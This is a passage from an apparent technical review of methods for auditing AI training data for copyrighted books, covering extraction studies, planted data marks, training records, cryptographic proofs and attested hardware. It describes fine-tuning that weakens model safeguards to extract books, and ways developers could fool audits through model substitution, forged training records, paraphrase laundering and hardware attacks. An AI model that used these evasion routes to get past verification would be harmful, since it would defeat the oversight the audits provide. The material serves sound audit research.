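| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The paper's headline figures for *Harry Potter* are slightly higher, at 95.8%, 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words. The longest matching passage from *Harry Potter* was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 821 for GPT-4.1, and chance can't plausibly explain either.

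The figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each one. Results also depended on how customers accessed the model. In an early trial, ChatGPT's website produced the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers could not reliably get through OpenAI's API.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested all four models on a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. None of the models could continue it. One book is too few to establish an error rate, so the case against false positives rests mainly on the 100-word minimum.

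### Open models, where no filter stands in the way

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that they could run themselves. With the weights, they didn't need to wait for a model to recite anything. They gave it 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

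p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the next correct token, given everything before it. If every factor is 0.9, p is about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. Researchers got the model to write out nearly the whole book from its first few words. But most of the models tested had memorised little of most of the books. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B, were extractable.

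The controls covered more than a single new novel. Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete only widely repeated quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. Llama models could complete no passages from four books published after their training, except popular quotations and standard text such as copyright notices. For one of those books, no other passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, compared with the threshold of 10⁻³.

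On average, the model would produce a passage at that threshold once in 1,000 attempts. An outside customer who asked 100 times would therefore have a 90% chance of never seeing it, while an auditor with the weights would find it in one calculation.

### A dispute over what counts as a match

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that this later training hides memorised text without removing it. The paper compared the two stages of Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has released both sets of weights. The base model reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words of a book. The instruction-trained version reproduced far less, but fine-tuning it on a different author's novels brought much of the text back. The paper also reported that fine-tuning weakened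 the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which then reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on both book studies described above, disputes that last figure. The measure pools 100 answers for each excerpt and counts every run of five or more words that matches the book, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words. The requests also contained detailed plot summaries, so a model might rebuild a short phrase from the names and events in them. Cooper wanted the same procedure run on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with those for unrelated books, but that comparison doesn't show how much the summaries helped the models produce matching phrases.

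A breakdown in Liu and colleagues' paper supports much of the criticism. When models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The evidence is much stronger for a few books. GPT-4o's answers reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and Cooper accepts the longest passages as genuine extraction. Auditors can avoid most of this dispute by reporting the length of each match.

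### Why silence proves little

A long reproduction is strong evidence that the wording was in the training data, but not that the developer used the owner's copy. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages for the reproduced passages. They failed to find about 13% of those longer than 150 words when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, and about 90% when it required an exact match. The higher figure had seemed to point to complete books as the source. A model can also complete a passage after its developer has deleted every exact copy from the training data.

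A model may fail to reproduce a book for several reasons. The developer may never have trained the model on it, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it. The model may also have memorised the text but refused the request, or a filter may have blocked the answer.

None of the four models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests could continue *The Duchess War* or the control novel. But *The Duchess War* is in Books3 and came out years before the models' training ended, so they may well have trained on it. Even an auditor with the weights can't rule out training because extraction fails. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued the company. Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of that novel from each model they tested.

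A successful extraction is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose an auditor can extract text from 5% of the books a developer used and from none of the books it didn't use. If the judge initially puts the probability that a book was used at 50%, a successful extraction proves the developer used it, but a failed one lowers the probability only to about 49%.

Refusals are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but a more persistent version of the test recovered further text. The model sometimes answered a request that it had refused earlier.

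An auditor can learn more from a blocked answer than from a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice giving a book's title and the position of the match. Liu and colleagues saw such notices for at least ten books, including *The Hunger Games* and *Sapiens*, and inferred that Google keeps copies of these works to check answers against. The filter responds to text the model has produced, so a notice suggests that the model can reproduce at least part of the book. It doesn't prove that Google trained on the copy in its index, and the auditor still can't read the blocked answer.

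### Hidden probabilities and substituted models

Ertan and colleagues assume in their courtroom protocol that an auditor can obtain the token probabilities that most membership tests need. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, checked 11 services in March 2025. Four, including Anthropic's, returned no probabilities, and two returned only one token's probability at each step. The others returned probabilities for the top five or top 20 tokens. Even those lists can be too short for a loss test, because they may omit the next word of the disputed text. Developers can have innocent reasons for limiting this information. Several restricted a related feature after researchers showed it could reveal a model's full set of probabilities.

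A service can also answer from a different model than the one it advertises. Cai and colleagues studied how companies could save money by substituting a smaller or lower-precision model. They describe how a dishonest company could recognise likely test questions, answer those with the genuine model and answer the rest with the cheaper one. They analyse this as a threat and don't report catching a company doing it.

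To defeat a training data audit, a developer could send the auditor's questions to a model that had never trained on the disputed books. The developer could recognise these questions fairly easily because they usually quote or describe the publisher's text. Records of customers' past chats are harder to tailor because the model gave those answers before the developer knew what an auditor would look for.

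Tests for substitution work best when the two models are very different. A classifier that uses only the models' answers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues asked classifiers to distinguish four models from their lower-precision versions, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself was no better, since it could usually give only its family name and developer, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name.

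Another statistical test compared many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected lower-precision versions of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. Larger models were easier to test, but a company can make detection harder by sending only some questions to the substitute model.

Relays are services that pass customers' questions on to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether a relay has substituted a different model for some or all of its answers. It builds a fingerprint of each advertised model from a reference service, checks whether the relay's answers match, and estimates what share came from a substitute. The main experiments use 16 models from ten families.

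All of these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. A relay's customer can get one from the original developer, and anyone can run an open model. A publisher auditing a closed model has no independent copy to compare with. The publisher could compare the service's answers about its books with answers to other questions, but a model also writes differently when the subject changes.

### What the weights or an unfiltered interface would add

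An auditor with the weights can bypass the output filter and run tests without the developer seeing the questions. The tests need not take a prohibitive amount of computing time. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 GPU-days, or about three hours each on a single graphics processor, although the largest commercial models would take longer.

An auditor who has the weights will still encounter refusals, because the developer trains those into the model. The auditor should therefore ask for the base model as well as the released one. In the Llama 3.1 405B comparison, testing only the instruction-trained version would have missed most of what the base model could reproduce.

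A developer unwilling to hand over the weights could offer an interface to the base model that returns its unfiltered text and token probabilities, and a log of the answers that the public filter blocked. This would allow most of the same measurements, though not the tests for unlearning that alter or inspect the weights. But the developer would still run the servers and see the questions, so the auditor would need evidence that the interface used the disputed model. Cai and colleagues suggest specialised hardware that can prove which model it is running, but the provider would have to adopt it.

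## Tests of marks planted in data before training

A publisher can prepare its text for a later audit by planting a randomly chosen mark in it before release.

### How a random draw fixes the false-positive rate

In the ranking test, the owner publishes one variant of a mark, chosen at random from a set of, for example, 1,000, and keeps the other 999 secret. All 1,000 variants are then ranked by the model's loss on them, lowest first. For any model that never trained on the published variant, that variant is equally likely to have any rank, so if it ranks first, p = 0.001.

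Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may happen to predict one string unusually well, but the owner had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that string, and the p-value already accounts for this chance. Privacy researchers use the same idea to measure memorisation. They add some random strings to the training data and withhold others for comparison, as *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes.

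The draw protects an innocent developer from a false accusation. It does nothing to stop a guilty one from removing the mark.

### Pooling weak marks

Evasion may weaken a mark without erasing it, so an owner will want to pool results from many documents. Suppose the owner makes a separate draw for each document and converts each published variant's rank to a percentile, where 100 means that the model finds it the easiest of all. In a model that never trained on the documents, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 28.9. For *n* documents,

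z = (average percentile − 50) · √n / 28.9.

Suppose evasion leaves the average at 55. With 50 documents, z ≈ 1.2 and p ≈ 0.11, which is weak evidence. With 200 documents, z ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 0.007. Reaching p = 0.0001 would take about 460 documents. If the average is only 51, the owner needs 25 times as many documents to reach the same p-values.

The average percentile is an AUC on a different scale, so an average of 55 corresponds to an AUC of 0.55.

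Each mark has to be drawn separately. If the owner puts the same mark in all 200 documents, the test has only one draw and one rank. But models learn repeated marks much better, so the owner has to trade off the number of different marks against the number of copies of each.

Pooling also depends on evasion leaving some signal in most documents. If all 200 marks share a form that one filter recognises, such as a string of random characters, the developer can remove them all at once. The average then returns to 50, and adding more documents doesn't help. The FPR is still correct, but the audit doesn't detect the use. If the developer's filter has a 40% chance of recognising the form, the owner's chance of detecting use can't rise much above 60%.

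Using several forms of mark limits how much a filter can weaken the test. With four forms in equal numbers, a filter that removes one lowers the average from 55 to 53.75 and raises p from 0.007 to about 0.03.

### Random strings and look-alike letters

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested the simplest mark, a string of random characters at the end of each document. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens. The models learned the string better as more documents carried it, with little gain beyond 200 documents. Longer strings were easier to detect, because a model's loss varies less from string to string when averaged over more characters. More training data weakened the mark, but a larger model offset this effect. With 256 marked documents, the mark stayed strong in a 410-million-parameter model as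 the training data grew.

The researchers also tested BLOOM, a much larger open model with 176 billion parameters, for accidental marks. These were hashes in its training data, which are effectively random strings that software computes from files. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the test detected hashes reliably once they had occurred about 90 times. One 128-character hash was more than ten standard deviations from the average after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes gave strong results only after more than 100. BLOOM's developers weren't trying to remove the hashes, so the results show what a large model can memorise but don't show whether marks would survive a developer's attempts to evade the test.

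Wei and colleagues' second mark replaces ordinary letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which readers can't tell apart from the originals but software treats as different characters. Choosing the substitutions separately for each word made this mark about as strong as a 20-character random string. Unlike random strings, look-alike marks weakened one another when several owners used them, because the model learned so many odd spellings that it also assigned higher probability to unpublished variants.

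### Copyright traps and invented facts

Mapmakers have added fictitious streets to their maps, and dictionary editors have added made-up words, to catch anyone who copied their work. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptation of this idea in which machine-written passages were inserted into books. The books were then used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on three trillion tokens. On books without traps, two existing tests of whether a book was in the training data barely beat guessing, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

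A 100-token trap gave an AUC of 0.75 when it appeared 1,000 times in a book, 0.64 at 100 times and 0.55 at ten. A 25-token trap reached only 0.56 at 1,000 repetitions. An owner would need about eight books, each with its own 100-token trap, to reach p = 0.01 at 1,000 repetitions, 24 books at 100 and roughly 170 at ten, according to the pooling formula. But 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, about as long as the average book in the experiment.

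Quantization, which can bring back text that unlearning suppressed, did the traps little harm. At 4 bits, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.70.

A mark can also be a false statement. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a language model write many different documents about it. To test whether a model had trained on these documents, they compared its loss on the original description with its loss on 1,000 versions that named other countries and ingredients.

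In models with 160 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, the test reached p < 0.05 when at least 256 documents mentioned the pie. The signal weakened as the training data grew to a billion tokens. Cui and colleagues then continued training OLMo-7B, an open model, on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The invented facts stood out by 5.4 standard deviations, and by 4.6 after further training on trivia questions.

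Auditors can also test for invented facts without token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. When asked about the pie, the model gave the planted answer 76.5% of the time.

### Marked paraphrases

Strings and traps add foreign material to the text. An alternative is to have a language model rewrite the text in several ways and publish one version.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a test in which a data owner has a model write several paraphrases of each document. The model uses a different secret key for each paraphrase, which makes it slightly favour certain words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model later predicts the published versions better on average than the private ones, that suggests it trained on them. Using more than five private versions per document barely improved the test.

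In a test of STAMP, a model with one billion parameters was trained further on 6.7 billion tokens, including marked versions of four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, while tests on single items did no better than guessing. Paraphrases made without secret keys gave p-values 18 to 212 times as high.

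These p-values overstate the evidence because STAMP uses a t-test instead of the ranking test. The t-test assumes that an innocent model finds the public and private versions equally easy on average. If the public key happens to favour common words, every public version becomes a little easier for any model, and adding documents makes this chance difference look more significant. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) drew 1,000 sets of keys and ran STAMP on models that had never trained on the marked text. On one benchmark, the test's FPR was supposed to be 5% but was actually 15.8%. Rastogi and colleagues reported no false positives, but they ran only a handful of trials on each dataset, too few to reveal an error rate like this.

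The owner can fix this by going back to a separate random draw for each document. Suppose the owner makes six versions of each of 600 documents and rolls a die for each document to decide which version to publish. If a model was not trained on the published versions, they will rank first about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about nine, regardless of which words the keys favour.

SPECTRA, the method in *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026), differs more from the ranking test. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A second model, the scoring model, measures how predictable each paraphrase is, and the owner publishes one that is about as predictable as the original. Later the owner checks whether the published paraphrase is more predictable, relative to the original, for the suspected model than for the scoring model.

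They tested this by further training a model with 410 million parameters on five billion tokens that included four marked datasets. All four p-values were below 10⁻¹¹, and 100 to 150 documents were enough to pass their threshold of 10⁻⁴. They say each dataset made up less than 0.001% of the training corpus. But according to token counts in the extended version of *Perturb Your Data* (2025), three of the four each made up about 0.003% of the five billion tokens, so the claim seems to hold only if the corpus includes the model's earlier training data.

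Because SPECTRA relies on a comparison with a scoring model, it loses the guarantee that the random draw provides. Two innocent models can respond differently to the same paraphrase even though neither trained on it. The extended version reports tests of five other models that had never trained on a marked set of scientific papers. A well-calibrated test would give p < 0.05 for about one innocent model in 20, but SPECTRA did so for three of the five, with a lowest value of 0.003. None of the five crossed the 10⁻⁴ threshold, but the method doesn't guarantee the same for other innocent models.

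Huang and colleagues designed a mark that keeps the guarantee and needs only a model's answers. They draw 250 word pairs at random and lightly edit the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The test checks whether the words in the chosen pairs also appear together unusually often in the model's text, compared with all the pairs they could have drawn. With 1,000 marked questions and models of two to nine billion parameters, it detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at an FPR of 5%. However, these models were fine-tuned on the questions, with three passes through them. When the marked text was only 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, the test worked on the two larger models but failed on the two smaller ones.

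### What happens when a developer interferes

Cui and colleagues tested three kinds of mark against two standard deduplication filters and a filter of their own that looks for statistically unusual text. The table combines their results with those of Huang and colleagues. "Light edits" means deleting words, swapping in synonyms or adding emoji, at a rate of 20–30%.

| Mark | Standard deduplication | Filter for unusual text | Rewriting |
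|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Survived | Found | Not tested |
| Repeated passages (traps) | About half removed | Found | Not tested |
| Invented facts | Survived | Not found | Not tested as an evasion |
| STAMP | Not tested | Not tested | Light edits: p < 0.05 in 5 of 9 tests |
| SPECTRA | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Word pairs | Not tested | Not tested | Light edits: p < 0.05 in 9 of 9 tests |

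The filter results depend heavily on the size of the marks. The random strings survived deduplication because they were only ten characters long, but Wei and colleagues used 80-character strings to show that marks hold up in larger models. The filters had to find 25 documents about Heritage Pie. Reliable detection of the mark took at least 256 documents, and an unknown pie becomes more conspicuous the more often it appears.

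The traps would probably do better than the table suggests, because this test used identical copies, which deduplication can catch. Shilov and colleagues vary each copy to avoid this. Changing four tokens in 100, evenly spaced, is enough to leave no run of 50 tokens shared between copies, and the model memorises the trap nearly as well as it does from identical copies. A filter for unusual text might still find the traps.

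Full paraphrasing is the obvious threat to all these marks, but there is little evidence about its effect. A random string has no meaning to preserve, so a paraphrase would presumably drop it. Invented facts should survive ordinary rewording, since models learned about the pie from paraphrased documents almost as well as from identical ones. They would be unlikely to survive the paraphrasing that Ertan and colleagues tested, which also removes names, numbers and dates. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested paraphrasing on marks in records of the steps that AI agents take. One type of mark was unaffected, while another lost about five points of AUC on two datasets. Marks in an agent's actions may well survive paraphrasing better than marks in prose.

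None of these studies tested STAMP, SPECTRA, word pairs or invented facts against an adaptive developer, one who knows what kind of mark to expect and designs a way to evade it. Cui and colleagues' filter comes closest, but it exploits weaknesses in the older marks, not in their own. Huang and colleagues say their method isn't meant to resist adversarial rewriting. Wei and colleagues concede that a developer can remove both of their marks, and that differentially private training may keep a model from learning them. The low p-values therefore apply to developers who train on the text as they find it.

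### Costs to readers and honest users

Publishers have to add a mark before they release a text. A newspaper can therefore mark future articles but not the decades of back issues already in public datasets, and reissuing an old book with a mark doesn't help if the developer has the earlier edition.

Some marks also damage the text. Look-alike letters interfere with search engines and indexing, and they spoil benchmarks. Rastogi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's score on a set of trivia questions fell from 68.9 to 44.3 when the questions contained look-alikes. With STAMP's paraphrases, the score was 66.3. *LexiMark* (2025) changes the text more gently, replacing selected words with less predictable synonyms, and reports that the meaning stays almost intact.

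Paraphrasing a whole text is harder for an author to accept. GPT-4 rated 99% of 1,000 rewritten abstracts acceptable or better, but when researchers judged 40 rewritten versions of their own abstracts, they wanted changes to 12. Scientists may accept a paraphrased abstract, but a novelist is unlikely to let a machine rephrase every sentence, and a reporter can't paraphrase a quotation. SPECTRA's paraphrasing model also turned an online conversation into a summary of it.

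Owners can hide strings, traps and invented facts in parts of a web page that visitors don't see. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler still collects such text. Hidden falsehoods can harm others besides unauthorised scrapers, though Cui and colleagues argue otherwise. Search engines, archives and developers who have paid for a licence may collect the same page. The public is also affected, because a model that has learned an invented fact, such as the existence of a fictional Argentine pie, will repeat it to users.

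### Keeping the draw secret and proving that it was random

The ranking test protects an accused developer only if a court can verify the draw. One of the 1,000 variants will always rank first, so an owner who tests the model before naming the published variant can fake a perfect result. Before the developer starts training, the owner should therefore publish a commitment to the marked documents, the full list of variants, the variant drawn and the scoring rule.

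A commitment proves when the owner fixed the mark but not that the choice was random. An owner could register the variant that existing models already predict most easily, such as apple pie instead of papaya pie. To prevent this, a trusted third party could choose the variant at random, or the owner could commit to a numbered list of variants and use the next public lottery result to select one.

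The owner also has to report every test. A publisher with 1,000 separately marked articles should expect one of them to rank first out of 1,000 even in a model trained on none of them. Presenting that article alone would appear to give p = 0.001 but would not be evidence of training, whereas pooling all 1,000 gives a valid result.

The data owner should keep the marks and their unpublished variants secret until the test is over. A developer who learns the published mark can find and delete it. If the unpublished variants leak onto the web, the developer may train on those too, which would spoil the comparison. Testing through the developer's own service reveals the variants to the developer, so an owner who expects to test later models should save some marks for those tests.

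Even a sound positive result does not show how the marked text reached the developer, who may have taken it from a pirate site or licensed it from a distributor. An owner can narrow this down by using a different mark for each outlet. But an accuser could post its own mark across public forums, and any model trained on those forums would then appear to have used the accuser's archive. A court would therefore want to search the web for other copies of the mark before treating it as evidence about one source.

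## Tests of training records, proofs and attested hardware

A developer can also keep a record of the training as it happens and let an auditor check it. A dishonest developer then has to falsify the record or get the disputed data into the model in a way the record doesn't show.

### Repeating selected training steps

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed such a record for a different dispute, in which someone steals a model and the owner wants to prove they trained it. The thief has the final weights but not the training history that produced them.

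During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, say every 100 steps. It also logs which items went into each batch, a hash (a digital fingerprint) of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. If the data is confidential, the developer can hold it back until the verifier asks for particular batches. The verifier can then use the hashes to check whether the developer has changed the data since logging it.

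The verifier first checks the starting point. Weights that the developer describes as random must pass a statistical test for the claimed distribution, and a model built on an earlier one must come with the earlier model's record. The verifier then loads a saved model, repeats the steps up to the next save, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the saved weights W. The segment passes if

d(W, W′) ≤ δ,

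where d is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier repeats only the few segments in each pass through the data where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues expected forged records to contain unusually large jumps.

### How false records passed

The verifier needs a tolerance because rounding errors can keep repeated training from exactly matching even an honest record. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported the first forged records that passed verification and took less work to produce than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the forgery depended on lax settings. In one experiment, the saved models were 100 training steps apart, and the tolerance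 let the repeated result differ from the record by about 10%. The verifier chooses both settings, and the forgery failed when Fang and colleagues made both ten times stricter.

They then produced false records that didn't depend on lax settings. A forger who had only the final weights and knew the verifier's settings could make a record while doing almost no training. Such records passed verification for two small image classifiers, even when the verifier repeated every segment. Other false records relied on the verifier checking only the largest changes.

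A fixed tolerance can't catch false records when the weights change very little. Suppose the tolerance is 0.008, and both the recorded segment and the verifier's repeat move the weights by no more than 0.001. The two results can then be at most 0.002 apart, so the segment passes whatever data the record names. Lowering the tolerance enough to prevent this would also reject honest records. Fang and colleagues instead tied the tolerance to the size of the change, so the discrepancy must be smaller than the change itself. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove it was the best possible rule, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and software. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to false records as unsolved.

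A developer hiding data is in a stronger position than a thief, because it has the full history of the real run and can use as much computing time as it likes on the forgery. But honestly training on other data is unlikely to produce the released weights, so the developer would have to construct a false history. When Fang and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random choices, the finished models were about nine-tenths as far apart as unrelated weights of the same overall size.

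### Testing whether the declared dataset is complete

Choi and colleagues adapted the method to prove which data a model was trained on. They tested it on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens.

Their first safeguard ties the random choices in training to the data. The developer hashes every item in the declared dataset and combines the hashes with a short number of its own to produce the random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one item gives a completely different order, so a developer who later swaps an item in the record gets an order that doesn't match the saved models. The safeguard also stops a forger from choosing substitute items to suit existing weights, as was done in the forging experiments described earlier.

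The second safeguard uses the model's short-lived memory of recent data. Each saved model should have an unusually low loss on the data the developer says it was just trained on. Checking 1% of the data this way, together with testing the data order, takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

| False record | Test of recent memory | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | Caught | A jump in the weights |
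| Invented models between real ones | Caught | The loss curve can look normal |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data left out of training | Flagged | Repeating the segment would confirm it |
| Undeclared data added to one segment (50% more web text, or 5% more code) | Missed | A jump in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |
| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments | Missed | Missed |

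The memory test can't catch additions, because the auditor doesn't know which text to try. A developer can also avoid the jump in the weights by replacing some declared data with undeclared data, although the memory test may then flag the omission. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the data isn't known in advance and so can't determine the seed.

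Liu and Sharma get around the problem with additions by fingerprinting the weights at every training step. Their software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions, hashes the result and adds the hash to a signed log in which each entry depends on the one before. While training continues, it reruns randomly chosen steps on the declared data. If the developer added other text to one of those steps, the rerun gives different weights, so the auditor can detect the addition without knowing what the text was.

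The tests used models with 100 million to two billion parameters and repeated 1% of the training steps. In the largest run, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method almost always detected additions, omissions and substitutions of the size that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, while Choi and colleagues' method often missed additions.

A few books could still get through. If the software repeats a share c of the steps, and m steps contain undeclared data, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

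1 − (1 − c)^m.

With c at 1%, this gives a 95% chance of detection for 300 steps. But the 34 O'Reilly books, at roughly 100,000 tokens each, would fill only seven batches of the size Choi and colleagues used. A developer who packed them into those seven batches would be caught about 7% of the time, or 52% if the software repeated a tenth of the steps. Shuffling the books into the rest of the data would spread them over many more steps and make detection far more likely.

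Liu and Sharma's log is also only as trustworthy as the program that signs it, which runs on the developer's machines. They scramble the program's code to protect its secrets, and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. Canon made a similar assumption about its cameras. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proof.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

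A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. To prove training, the developer commits to the data and weights and then proves that each update followed from them by the agreed rules. The chance of proving a false statement is negligible, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat any training steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training method stays public, because the verifier has to know which rules to check.

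These proofs are very slow to generate. According to Liu and Sharma, *zkDL* (2023), presented in its paper as the first such system for deep learning, takes just under a second per update for a network with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each update of a model with 100 billion parameters would take nearly three hours. Kaizen, a system from 2024, can combine the proofs of many updates into one, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that it takes about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, 18,000 updates would take about six months, and GPT-2 is a larger model. They also cite a figure of about 100 hours for proving that a developer added the promised privacy noise while training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

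Fine-tuning is easier to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point, because light fine-tuning leaves the large model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that also covers compliance with a policy on allowed data. The proof fails if the developer uses a forbidden item, skips or reorders updates, or exceeds a quota for some type of data.

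Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

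With a proof of the model's loss, a publisher can run a loss test on its own books without seeing the weights or trusting the loss that the developer's server reports. But the proof shows nothing directly about the training data, and a proved loss is no better evidence of training than any other loss. Pooling 10,000 passages might help, though at 131 seconds each the proofs would take about 15 days.

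*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on that dataset. Auditors can later ask for the result of any computation on them. A publisher could therefore have the committed data searched for its text without anyone outside the company reading the rest.

### Attested hardware

Secure hardware can provide assurance with less computation than cryptographic proofs. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it ran. In 2025 Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype called Attestable Audits, which runs safety tests on a model inside such an area. This lets the model's owner keep the weights private and the auditor keep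 the test questions private. The prototype tests finished models, but an attestation could also cover a training run.

However, the owner of the machine can attack it physically. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wrote that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited access to a chip to be able to defeat its attestation. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that supported this view. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between processor and memory in servers with Intel's and AMD's protections and extracted secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. A developer with such a key could sign a statement about a training run that never happened.

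Shavit proposed inspecting the chips afterwards for signs of physical attack, since most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide. Inspection may be less effective against equipment placed between the processor and its memory, because the developer might remove the equipment before the inspector arrives.

Shavit wanted attestation for a system governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs. Each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The chip would store a hash of the copy where the developer couldn't alter it. An inspector who later found a hash would demand a training record that accounted for it. The random timing matters because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could load a harmless model just beforehand.

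### Data laundered before the commitment

Suppose a developer has a language model paraphrase a publisher's books, deletes the originals and commits to a dataset that contains only the paraphrases. The developer then trains a model on exactly that dataset and records everything honestly.

| Design | Why the laundered dataset passes | What could still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The repeated steps match | Paraphrases in the batches the verifier requests |
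| Choi and colleagues | The data order and the model's memory fit the paraphrases | Paraphrases anywhere in the dataset, which the auditor can read |
| Liu and Sharma | Every log entry is true | Paraphrases, if the developer discloses the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every update is correct | Nothing, unless the auditor can also have the data searched |
| Attested training | The signed statement is true | Only what the attested program reports about the data |
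| Shavit's snapshots | The record accounts for every hash | Paraphrases, if the inspection covers the data's content |

A dataset that contains a paraphrased novel would pass even with a perfect proof, because the proof links the committed dataset to the model but doesn't show how the dataset was made. A zero-knowledge proof can make the problem worse, because it hides the data from an auditor who might have recognised the novel by reading it. A search for the publisher's exact wording, through ZkAudit for example, would correctly find no match, so the auditor would have to request a search for similar meaning instead.

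*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests another way to inspect confidential data, which is to have an AI system that both sides trust read it and report only a conclusion that reveals nothing sensitive. The document estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that such systems must first become harder to manipulate. In a copyright audit, the developer would control everything the system read and could include text meant to mislead it.

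The more direct remedy is to start the record when the developer collects the data. The record would contain a hash of each file as it arrived, the file's source and date, and every program that later changed it. If a language model rewrote a book, the record would have to include the original book, because that was the model's input. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) similarly describes data verification as showing that data came legitimately from the providers a developer names. It found that developers could in theory offer such evidence but usually made general claims that nobody could check.

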